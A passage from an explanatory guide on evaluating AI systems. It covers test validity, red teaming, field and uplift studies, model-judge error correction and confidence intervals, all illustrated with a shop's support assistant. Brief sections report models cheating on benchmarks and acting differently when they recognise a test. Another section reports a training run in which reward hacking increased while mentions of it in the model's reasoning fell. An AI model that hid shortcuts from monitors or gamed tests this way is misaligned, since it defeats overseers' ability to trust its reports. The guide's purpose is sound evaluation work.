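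Measurement can show the shop what it gives up by choosing one metric over another but, as NIST's risk framework acknowledges, not how to resolve the trade-off. That decision depends on values and needs an open justification.

### Whether a test measures the right property

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. If the shop uses multiple-choice questions to test whether its assistant is truthful about policy, a high score is good evidence that the assistant can recognise the policy but poor evidence that it tells the truth to a customer who keeps insisting on an exception.

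One way to check is to compare several tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two criteria from psychology. Tests of the same property should agree with each other, which is called convergent validity. They should also agree with each other more than with tests of different properties, which is called discriminant validity. The simplest model behind this idea treats a test score x as

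x = λc + e

where c is the property that nobody can observe directly, λ is how strongly the score responds to it, and e is everything else that affects the score. If two tests respond strongly to the same c, their scores should rise and fall together.

The shop could try this on several versions of the assistant. Staff would grade each version's conversations for truthfulness, and the shop would separately test each version with direct questions about policy. If the versions with higher policy scores also get higher staff grades, that is some evidence that the grades measure truthfulness. If the grades rise with a measure of politeness instead, the graders have probably been rewarding a pleasant tone.

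Researchers who write public benchmarks often neglect such checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed language model benchmarks from six leading conferences. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 to 2,189, screening by a language model left 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445. They recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its makers based on the results.

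Of the articles, 78.2% defined the property they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, means different things to different people. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3%, the makers chose all their test items simply because they were easy to get, and in another 27.0% they chose some of them for that reason. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

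These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and everything after 2024. Still, a recount would be unlikely to raise the 16% figure above 50%.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks. They suit a private test just as well, such as the shop's test of truthfulness about policy:

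| Recommendation | What the shop could do |
|---|---|
| Define the property | Decide whether leaving out an exception counts as a misstatement |
| Measure only that property | Accept a correct answer even if its format is wrong |
| Use representative test items | Draw questions at random from past conversations, and reword some of them |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Note which questions date from before the last policy change |
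| Prepare for contamination | Keep some questions from the developers |
| Use statistics to compare systems | Report the uncertainty of each score |
| Analyse the errors | Read the wrong answers and sort them by cause |
| Justify the test's validity | Explain why the score should predict what customers experience |

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. Bean and colleagues suspect it in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, because models do markedly worse on newly written problems of the same kind. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school maths, but are more cautious about treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning, since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

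A benchmark can also become too easy to be informative. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used reports on 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026 to rank 158 benchmarks by how well they separate models, how much room for improvement they leave and how widely developers of capable models use them. GSM8K came 140th. Tau2-bench-Telecom, which is closer to the shop's needs because it simulates customer support at a phone company, came 20th. The average score on it, weighted toward stronger models, was already about 89%, but models near the top scored 64 points higher than those near the bottom. The shop could use it to rule out a weak model but not to choose between the best ones. It would still need its own test, because a model that applies a phone company's rules correctly may not apply the shop's correctly.

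### Matching the test method to the question

Even a valid test can only answer certain questions. Four common methods differ in what they can tell the shop:

| Method | Question it can answer | Use at the shop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark or other fixed questions | Can the system do a known task, and has a new version improved? | Policy questions with agreed answers | Anything nobody thought to ask |
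| Adversarial testing by people (red teaming) | Can a determined person make the system fail, and how? | Testers try to get another customer's address | How often the failure occurs in ordinary use |
| Field test | What happens when people use the system for their own purposes? | Recruited customers bring their own orders and problems | Rare failures |
| Uplift study | How much better do people do with the system than without it? | Some customers get the assistant and others get only the help pages | Why the difference arises |

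NIST's pilot was part of the ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) programme, which uses the first three methods together. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, who wrote the pilot report, tested seven applications from five organisations in three scenarios. NIST uses fixed questions to confirm that a system can do what its developer claims, red teaming to find out how harm could occur and to stress-test the safeguards, and field testing to look at good and bad effects in regular use. According to a NIST fact sheet, field tests can also show how often an effect occurred and for whom.

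In the scenario closest to the shop's data disclosures, a chatbot had to discuss a television series without revealing spoilers, which stood in for private or dangerous information. The chatbot failed if it revealed a spoiler or withheld information it was allowed to give. The shop should also count both kinds of failure, because an assistant that refuses to tell customers about their own orders protects privacy but doesn't help them.

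The television chatbot's risk score was 2.29 on three fixed questions about *Friends*, 3.55 under attack and 4.29 in realistic use. Whether realistic use appears riskier than attacks depends on who does the scoring. The score for realistic use was 5.00 based on viewers' questionnaires but 3.58 based on ratings by NIST's trained annotators, slightly below the annotators' 3.75 for attacks. The shop should collect both kinds of score, because customers notice problems that matter to them but may not know that an answer about the returns policy was wrong.

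A chatbot that withholds plot twists may still reveal addresses, so the spoiler test also has a construct validity problem. In an interview with AFCEA, an association for people who work in military and government technology, NIST described ARIA as a research programme not designed for oversight or certification. The shop can reasonably borrow ARIA's combination of methods without treating a low ARIA score as a safety certificate. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run this type of evaluation.

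None of these three methods shows what would have happened without the AI system. An uplift study does:

uplift = success rate with the system − success rate without it

Suppose 10% of customers who have only the help pages leave with their problem unsolved, compared with about 4% of those who use the assistant. The assistant's uplift is about six percentage points. The same calculation applies to misuse. Researchers who worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon want to know how much it adds to what that person could do with a search engine.

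Guidance on such studies is still new. NIST is taking comments on its uplift draft until 22 February 2027. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, adapt established practice from fields such as medicine and economics. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the AI system, so that the groups are otherwise alike. They ask for four kinds of validity and add a principle about openness and repeatability. Applied to the shop:

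- Statistical conclusion validity: enough customers take part for the shop to distinguish a real difference from chance.
- Internal validity: the assistant caused the difference, and not, say, a sale that brought in easier questions.
- Construct validity: the count of solved problems leaves out customers who gave up.
- External validity: the result also holds for other customers and other months.

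AI makes these conditions harder to meet. The supplier may update the model halfway through the trial. Customers without the assistant may ask another chatbot instead, which would make the benefit of the shop's assistant over no AI look smaller than it is.

### Planning several tests together

The shop will usually need to combine more than one method. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft procedure for doing this, AI 200-2, which was open for comment until 6 October 2026. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation puts its AI system through "Events" and "Tools" to produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. The draft is meant to suit every kind of AI system, so it leaves the choice of tests to the organisation.

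Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the draft's four stages. At the shop, they could work as follows:

1. Articulate and organise. The shop writes down that it wants to know whether the assistant can pay refunds and look up orders without unacceptable losses.
2. Define and construct. It defines a wrong refund and a disclosure, then designs a red-teaming session and a set of refund conversations.
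3. Apply and measure. It runs the tests and collects the data.
4. Synthesise and interrogate. It works out what the results mean for the decision and looks for reasons to doubt them.

Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, likes that the draft has no standard list of tests. In Marks's experience, organisations can become very good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. Marks would ask what the evaluators wanted to learn, why they chose their measurements, what assumptions affected the results and what they left untested. The shop can ask its supplier the same questions. Without a list, though, a small shop with no specialist may not know which tests to consider.

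According to Marks, the draft also warns that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). If the shop judges its developers by 500 policy questions, they can copy the 500 answers into the assistant's instructions. The score will rise without helping customers who ask different questions. Secret questions and occasional field tests make this harder.

### Who sets the threshold, and when

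NIST leaves the shop to set the threshold. The assistant's developers know most about what it can do, but they also want to see it released, so they should advise on the threshold and someone else at the shop should set it.

*Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft written for NIST, suggests who might decide what is acceptable. Staff enter the risks of individual systems in a register, which is used to compile a summary of risks to the whole enterprise, overseen by senior leaders. The shop's support team would enter ten disclosures a month at an estimated $200,000. The directors could compare this risk with card fraud or a warehouse fire and decide how much of it to accept. They should also hear from customers, who are harmed by disclosures but have no seat on the board.

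The directors need to decide what result is acceptable before the test. If they wait and the test finds wrong refunds in 2.6% of conversations, a manager who has promised a launch date will argue for a 3% limit, and a manager who dislikes the project will argue for 1%. If they set the limit first, they have to argue about costs, because nobody yet knows which limit the assistant would pass. *Transparency in government evaluation research*, guidance from the UK government, recommends detailed analysis plans partly to stop evaluators from changing their criteria after seeing the results. The plan should specify the metric, the size of the test and the threshold, because otherwise the shop could keep its 2% limit but stop counting wrong refunds under $10.

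A limit set in advance can still be wrong. If the accountants discover that a wrong refund costs $60 instead of $40, the shop has a good reason to tighten the limit. It should record the old limit, the new one and the reason for the change, and report the latest result against both limits.

### The objection that harm has no price

Some people would object to putting any price on a disclosure. If the assistant gives a customer's new address to a violent former partner, the $20,000 figure covers only what the shop would pay. It leaves out the harm to the customer, who never agreed to the risk.

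This is a fair criticism of the figure, but a shop that refuses to name a price still implies one through its decisions. Suppose a safer look-up tool would cost $50,000 a month and prevent nine of the ten disclosures. If the shop turns it down, it is treating each prevented disclosure as worth less than about $5,600. Writing the price down at least lets other people object to it. The shop can also often manage without an exact price. To put disclosures ahead of wrong refunds, it only has to believe that one disclosure is worse than losing $8,000, and anyone who has thought about the violent former partner will agree.

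The objection is stronger against using prices alone, because a large enough saving on refunds would then justify any number of disclosures. The shop can rule this out by setting a limit of one disclosure a month, whatever the saving, and using prices only to choose between designs that meet it. That limit still allows about twelve disclosures a year, and the shop should be prepared to explain to its customers why it accepted them.

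## Running the tests and scoring the outputs

Once the shop has settled its metrics and thresholds, it can start testing. It should expect mistakes in the test itself, which can affect scores much more than any difference between two versions of the assistant. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) raised an unchanged model's score on a physics benchmark from 13% to 95% by removing flawed questions and correcting the marking.

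### The test procedure

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide from July 2026, sets out a procedure for automated tests, in which a program or a model marks the outputs. The Network consists of nine countries and the European Union, and it wrote the guide for outside evaluators, as a complement to NIST AI 800-2. The guide does not cover red teaming or the special problems of systems that act through tools, but its steps suit the shop's assistant well enough:

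1. Write the protocol. The shop lists the test conversations, the assistant's instructions and settings, and the rules for marking.
2. Elicit. Testers adjust prompts and settings on practice questions until the assistant performs at the level they want to measure.
3. Run the test, starting with a few conversations so that faults come to light cheaply.
4. Inspect the transcripts, especially failures and odd results.
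5. Debug. Testers fix each fault, record it and decide which parts to run again.

The last three steps repeat. The Network advises alternating between small debugging runs and larger ones until the set-up works, and only then starting the full run.

Reading transcripts takes time, but it can show why an answer failed, which a total score cannot. Suppose the assistant fails 12 policy questions. It may have misread the policy in five of them, while a length limit cut off a correct answer in the other seven. The shop would then need to fix its test before it could conclude much about its assistant.

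The Network also recommends keeping complete logs of inputs, outputs and tool use, as well as the scores, settings and versions of the model and test code. If the shop finds a scoring error in June, it can rescore the old transcripts without repeating the test. Each log should have a label stating its purpose, so that nobody mistakes a debugging run for a final result.

### When to adapt the prompts

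Evaluators who compare models should score all the outputs by the same rules. Whether they should also give every model the same prompt depends on what they want to know.

Suppose the assistant's current model answers 95% of policy questions correctly and a rival model answers 91% with the same instructions, which the shop's developers wrote for the current model. After the developers spend a day adapting the instructions to the rival, it answers 97% correctly. To find out what would happen if it switched models overnight, the shop should hold the instructions constant and use the 91%. To choose a model for the next two years, it should adapt the instructions to each model with about the same effort and use the 97%.

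Elicitation can also inflate a score. Suppose the developers try 20 versions of the instructions on 100 questions. Each version has a true accuracy of 90%, and their scores differ only by chance. The best of the 20 will still score about 95% on average, and the developers will probably attribute the higher score to its wording.

To prevent this, the Network recommends dividing the questions into three non-overlapping sets. Testers use two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. With 500 policy questions, the shop might use 5, 370 and 125. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb. The shop would do better to tune on fewer questions and keep more for the final test, because at an error rate of 4% it would expect only five errors in 125 questions.

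### Exact match, rubrics and people

The easiest way to score an output is exact match, in which a program compares the output with a reference answer. This works well for refunds, because the shop can compare the amount in the payment log with the amount the rules require, but it works badly when a correct answer can take several forms.

Ansari and colleagues give an example from PHYBench, a physics benchmark, in which a model calculated the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the answer key had √6P/18. The two are equal, but the scoring program gave the model zero. Of the 56 apparent errors that the auditors checked on PHYBench, 40 were mistakes by the scoring program. On PRISM-Physics, which also used fixed scoring rules, 48 of 74 were scoring mistakes. On UGPhysics, where a language model helped with the scoring, 3 of 22 were. The benchmarks also have different questions, so the type of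 scoring may not explain the whole gap.

Evaluators can sometimes avoid a scoring difficulty by changing the question. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Many of the answers were formulas, so the researchers supplied values for the quantities involved and asked for a number. They still found, after the final runs, that two of the problems did not fully specify their conventions, and they had to accept more than one answer.

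The shop could similarly replace "What is your returns policy?" with "What is the last day I can return this coat?" The answer is easy to check, but a wrong answer may come from bad arithmetic rather than a misunderstanding of the policy. Such questions also don't test whether the assistant can explain the policy to a confused customer. The Network warns that automatic scoring can push evaluators towards measuring properties that a machine can mark easily.

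For longer answers, evaluators write a rubric, which defines each possible mark. The shop's rubric for policy answers might have three levels:

- 0: the answer contradicts the policy.
- 1: nothing in the answer is false, but it omits an exception that applies to this customer.
- 2: the answer is correct and complete for this customer.

The shop has to decide before the test whether a score of 1 counts as a misstatement. It can also combine a rubric with exact match. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of 56 research tasks, checks results with programs and uses rubrics written by physicists to judge whether the work is good enough to publish.

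People can apply a rubric, and their marks are usually the standard for checking every other method. But if marking a conversation takes $5 of staff time, marking 10,000 costs $50,000. Markers can also be influenced by seeing a model's verdict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the form for human markers displayed a model's verdict on each item, which biased their own verdicts towards it. The shop should hide the model's verdict from its staff, or it will overestimate how often the model is right.

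### How often model judges are wrong

A language model used to score outputs, called a model judge, can score 10,000 conversations overnight. Recent studies comparing model judges with people found the judges useful but far from perfect.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs (87% sensitivity) and rejected 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs (97% specificity).

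*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used a judge to check whether products recommended by language models existed in a catalogue. The judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other. These partly cancelled out, so the 24 errors moved the overall rate by only four percentage points. That is acceptable for estimating a rate, but a shop that used such a judge to decide which customers to repay would get 24 decisions wrong.

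A judge might also favour outputs from its own developer's models. The judge in this study shared a developer with one of the four models that made the recommendations, but it did not see which model had written each one. Its net error was 4.1 percentage points for that model and 3.9 for the other three, so there was no sign of favouritism. On one of the catalogues, though, a simple word-matching rule had a smaller net error than the judge, so the shop should try a simple rule before paying for a judge.

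### Correcting the flagged rate

Suppose a judge reads the assistant's replies in 1,000 conversations and flags 80 of them, or 8%, for misstating shop policy. The judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The true rate is half the flagged rate:

| | Misstates policy | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 912 | 920 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

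The shop sees only the totals of 80 and 920, but it can work out the rest. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the fact that flags come from two sources, real failures that the judge catches and acceptable replies that it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

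true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the assistant, this is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the correction in a form that is easier to remember. The judge flags 5% of acceptable replies and 80% of misstatements, so the flagged rate would be 5% if no replies were misstatements and 80% if all of them were. The observed rate of 8% is 3 points above the bottom of this 75-point range, so the estimated misstatement rate is 3/75, or 4%.

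*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that, without correction, imperfect judges overstate the frequency of rare outcomes and understate that of common ones. The shop's judge overstates the rate of misstatements whenever the true rate is below 20%, and it also makes improvements look smaller than they are. If an update halved misstatements from 4% to 2%, the flagged rate would fall only from 8% to 6.5%, and the shop might conclude that the update had hardly helped.

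The correction needs a judge that does better than guessing. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge flags failures and acceptable replies at the same rate, and the formula divides by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that results become unstable when the sum is only slightly above 1.

### The human-marked sample

The shop estimates its judge's sensitivity and specificity by having staff label some of the conversations the judge has scored. Suppose staff label 50 conversations as containing misstatements, of which the judge flagged 40, and 200 as acceptable, of which it passed 190. This gives a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, but both are estimates from small samples.

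An error in the specificity matters most, because nearly all conversations are acceptable. If the true specificity were 94%, the corrected rate would be 2.7% instead of 4%, and if it were 96%, the rate would be 5.3%. A ten-point error in the sensitivity would change the corrected rate by only about half a percentage point.

Lee and colleagues add up the uncertainty from each source:

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² c(1 − c)/a + r² s(1 − s)/b] / (s + c − 1)²

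Here *f* is the flagged rate among *n* conversations, *r* is the corrected rate, *c* is the specificity measured on *a* acceptable conversations, and *s* is the sensitivity measured on *b* failures. If the judge reads 10,000 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for *r* runs from about 0% to 8%. About 95% of the variance comes from the 200 conversations that staff marked acceptable, so having the judge read another 100,000 would barely narrow the interval.

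The shop would have got a better estimate without the judge. If staff had marked 250 randomly chosen conversations and found ten misstatements, the interval for the misstatement rate would have been about 2% to 7%. Lee and colleagues work out when a judge with this correction gives better estimates than human marking alone, and a specificity of 95% is too low for a failure this rare.

A very small sample can produce an impossible result. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue depended on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. If the shop gets a negative rate, it should mark more conversations rather than round the rate up to zero and report that the assistant is perfect.

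Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the judge. Staff mark a random sample, and the shop uses the judge's results on all the conversations to adjust what they found:

estimate = h + λ(f − g)

In this formula, h is the failure rate staff found in the sample, g is the share of the sample that the judge flagged, and f is the share of all conversations that it flagged. For example, if staff find misstatements in 4% of 250 sampled conversations, and the judge flags 8% of both the sample and all 10,000 conversations, the estimate is 4%. If the judge had instead flagged 10% of the sample, the shop would suspect that the sample contained more failures than usual and lower its estimate.

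The weight λ determines how much the estimate relies on the judge. The original method sets it at 1, which would give the shop a margin of error of about 2.9 percentage points, worse than the 2.4 points it would get from the staff's marks alone. A later version, PPI++, chooses the weight that reduces the uncertainty most. For the shop, that weight is about 0.4, and the margin falls to about 2.0 points. Marking another 100 conversations by hand would achieve about the same improvement for $500, so the judge is worth using if it costs less than that.

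Each method makes an assumption about the sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that the Rogan–Gladen correction lets evaluators reuse the judge's sensitivity and specificity for a different model if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on it. Prediction-powered inference needs marked outputs from the model under test, and Lee and colleagues show that it can go wrong if the marked sample has a different mix of conversations from the rest. The study of scientific reviews applied its judge's error rates to pairs of human reviews, although its marked sample contained no such pairs, and described this as "a plausible but untested assumption". When the supplier replaces the assistant's model, the shop should have staff mark a fresh random sample rather than assume that the judge's error rates still hold.

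### Wrong answer keys

The people who write reference answers sometimes make mistakes. Ansari and colleagues had physicists examine six benchmarks. Of 308 apparent errors by a model, 194 came from flawed questions or wrong reference answers, 95 came from the marking, and only 19 were real. These figures do not show that most questions in the benchmarks are flawed, because for four of the six, the physicists looked only at questions on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. Flawed questions are bound to be common among those.

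Chandra and colleagues had a similar experience with their unpublished problems. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a post about it by one of them, Suvrat Raju. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties. When the researchers looked into the answers marked wrong, the model insisted that it was right, and in several cases the experts who had supplied the reference answers found subtle errors in their own calculations. After the corrections, it scored 49 out of 50.

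Checking only the answers marked wrong introduces a bias, because it misses cases where the model and the answer key share a mistake. Evaluators should also check a random sample of the answers marked right. It helps if the checker works out the answer before seeing the model's or the key's.

The shop's answer key can go out of date when the policy changes. If 10 of its 500 reference answers still gave last year's returns period, an assistant that misstates policy 4% of the time would appear to do so nearly 6% of the time. If the assistant's instructions contained the same old period, the test would show no errors on those ten questions.

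### Questions the model has seen

Chandra and colleagues tried to rule out contamination by collecting problems without published solutions and asking the contributors not to publish them soon. They still could not exclude leaks, because some contributors had used AI tools to help solve the problems.

Leading models also remember a lot of background material. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web access and 46 without it, and most of the other agents did only slightly worse offline. Remembering published methods is a legitimate ability in a physicist or a model, but evaluators cannot tell from a score whether a model did that or illegitimately remembered the answer to a test question.

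The shop can check by writing new questions about the same rules. If the assistant gets 97% of the old questions right but only 90% of the new ones, the shop should expect accuracy closer to 90% with customers. It should also make sure the assistant cannot look up the answers during the test. The Network reports that models may search for benchmark answers online or find solution files that testers left behind. It recommends cutting off internet access when the task doesn't need it and scanning transcripts for cheating.

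### Tests that are too easy, or seem too hard

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer separate them. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (a set of very hard mathematics problems), 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the security benchmark ExploitBench. A better model could hardly improve on these scores.

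A benchmark can be saturated even when scores are low, if many of the remaining questions are flawed. Zhu and colleagues ranked Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects, first among 158 benchmarks, partly because models still had so much room to improve. But a ranking based on reported scores cannot show whether models score low because the questions are hard or because they are flawed. Ansari and colleagues examined 98 of the exam's physics questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were consistently marked wrong, and found that 86 of the questions were flawed.

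The effect was larger still on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems. GPT-5.6 Sol's published score was 32%. Ansari and colleagues did not have the official answers, so they derived their own for 56 of the 70 problems. The model scored 83% on these before they repaired any questions, and 87.5% on the 54 they kept afterwards. The two sets of problems differ, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it.

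A high score on short, well-defined questions also leaves harder work untested. Sous (2026), who co-wrote the audit, writes in the plain-language account *Is Physics Dead?* that models working on a research project still make inconsistent choices and forget earlier results. On the longer tasks in *FrontierPhysics*, no set-up passed more than 46 of 168 attempts. Once the shop's assistant answers nearly every policy question correctly, the shop should test it on conversations in which customers argue, change their story or ask about three orders at once.

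### Test conditions that differ from the plan

Weak elicitation makes a system look less capable than it is. If testers ask the assistant for another customer's address in one clumsy way and it refuses, they have learned little about what a persistent attacker could obtain. They should try several approaches, record each one, and read the failed attempts to see whether the assistant was unable to help or declined to.

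The system under test may also differ from the one the testers think they are testing. According to the Network, a provider may run a model with reduced numerical precision to save money, or a software fault may format the messages wrongly. Either can make the answers worse without producing an error message. The Network suggests comparing a few early results with published scores and investigating any large difference.

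Evaluators also need to consider which safeguards are active during a test. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond an authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when tested without the released product's safeguards. That figure is useful for understanding how the model behaves by itself, but it probably overstates the risk to customers who use the model with its safeguards.

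At the shop, the most likely source of error is the copy of the refund tool. If it fails to respond, the assistant will pass every refund request to staff and finish the test without making a wrong refund. The score alone will look like a good result, but a tester who reads five transcripts will notice the problem.

A harder problem is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. They may notice artificial wording or an implausible situation, such as a customer called Test User with order number 12345. Some models write in their reasoning that they appear to be in a test. The Network recommends reporting these remarks with the results, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that researchers are still working out how to measure this. The shop can remove obvious clues by basing its tests on real conversations, with personal details changed.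 It can then compare the results with the assistant's behaviour towards real customers.

### A measure spoiled by training on it

Developers can also ruin a measure by training a model on it. For example, many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators search it for signs of reward hacking, which means using a shortcut to get a good grade without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes Google's analysis of a small training run to estimate what happens when a model's written reasoning can affect its reward in training.

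During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. An evaluator who counted only the words would have reported a great success. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

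Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that training on the reasoning caused the drop in the other run. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the effect might be larger or smaller elsewhere.

The shop could make the same mistake without training a model. Suppose the assistant writes an internal note whenever it makes an exception to the refund rules, and the shop rewards its developers for reducing the number of notes. The developers could earn the reward most easily by changing the instructions so that the assistant writes fewer notes, while the 2,000 wrong refunds a month continue. The shop should use the notes to find problems, and should judge the developers by comparing refunds with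 order records, which the assistant cannot edit.

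## Stating how certain a test result is

Suppose the shop has fixed its marking, and the assistant passes 450 of 500 test conversations. The pass rate is 90%, but another 500 conversations of the same kind would probably give a slightly different rate. The shop needs to know how much the rate is likely to vary before basing a decision on it. This uncertainty is about the test result and is separate from how sure the assistant claims to be of its answers.

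Much of the current practice goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, by Miller (2024) of the AI company Anthropic. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* applies formulas that other sciences had used for decades to tests of language models. It treats the test questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. Later researchers have developed methods for small tests, comparisons of many systems at once, and failures too rare to appear in the test.

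### Standard errors and confidence intervals

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one random set of test conversations to another. For a pass rate p measured on n conversations, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the assistant, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/500) = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 87.4% to 92.6%. If the shop repeated the whole test many times with fresh conversations, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true pass rate. The standard error is divided by the square root of the number of conversations, so an interval half as wide takes four times as many conversations.

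The interval matters most when the score is close to a limit. Suppose 10 of the 500 conversations ended in a wrong refund. The rate is 2%, with an interval of about 1.1% to 3.6% (using a method for small counts explained below). That means between 1,100 and 3,600 wrong refunds a month, at a cost of $44,000 to $146,000. If the directors had set a limit of 3%, the assistant's score would be within it, but the true rate could still be above 3%. The directors should decide before the test whether only the score has to be within the limit or the whole interval.

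Readers also need to know what a published range means. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* criticizes developers for often publishing a score with a "±" figure but not explaining what the figure represents. The shop could truthfully report the same result as 90% ± 1.3 (one standard error) or 90% ± 2.6 (a 95% interval). A range of one standard error either side misses the true value about one time in three, so a reader who mistakes it for a 95% interval will be far too confident.

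### Conversations that resemble each other

The basic formula assumes that the conversations are independent. But the shop might write 100 templates, such as a customer returning a coat without a receipt, and make five variants of each by changing the product or the wording. An assistant that mishandles one variant will tend to mishandle the others.

For groups of equal size m, with a correlation ρ between results in the same group, the standard error becomes

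SE × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the correlation is 0.3, the shop multiplies the standard error of 1.34 points by √2.2 and gets 2.0 points. The interval widens to 86.1–93.9%, and the 500 conversations give about as much precision as 227 unrelated ones. At a correlation of 1, they would give as much as 100.

Miller gives a version for groups of any size:

SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

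Here each s is the score on one question and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. A pair adds to the total when the system gets both questions right or both wrong.

The size of the correction is hard to guess. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, which also groups its questions by passage. The shop therefore has to calculate the correction from its own results. It will usually learn more from a new template than from a sixth variant of an old one.

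### Comparing two versions

A new version of the assistant passes 460 of the same 500 conversations. It fixes 30 cases that the old version failed and breaks 20 that the old version passed:

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 430 | 20 | 450 |
| Old version fails | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 460 | 40 | 500 |

The gain is 2 percentage points. If the shop ignores that both versions had the same conversations, it combines the two standard errors as √(1.34² + 1.21²) = 1.8 points, and the interval for the gain runs from −1.5 to +5.5 points.

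A paired comparison looks at the difference on each conversation instead. With f cases fixed and b broken, the standard error is

SE = √{[(f + b)/n − ((f − b)/n)²]/n}

This comes to √[(0.1 − 0.0004)/500], or 1.4 points, and the interval shrinks to −0.8 to +4.8. Pairing helps because some conversations are hard for both versions, and that shared difficulty cancels out. Miller calls the improvement "free", since it takes no extra testing, only a record of which conversations each version passed. (If the conversations come from templates, the shop has to allow for the grouping here too.)

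Even the paired interval includes zero, so the shop cannot rule out that the new version is slightly worse. Nor can it conclude that the update made no difference, because a gain of 4 points is also consistent with the data. Whatever the interval, somebody should read the 20 broken conversations, because a pass rate doesn't measure how serious each failure is.

### How many conversations to test

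The shop could have seen this coming. Miller's formula for the number of questions needed in a paired comparison comes down to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/d²

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting and v is the variance of the difference on a single question. The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference that does not exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d if there is one.

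The shop can estimate v from an earlier comparison or a small trial run. For the two versions of the assistant, v is about 0.1, so the shop needs about 1,960 conversations to detect a gain of 2 points. With 500, it could reliably detect only a gain of about 4 points. In a similar example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000.

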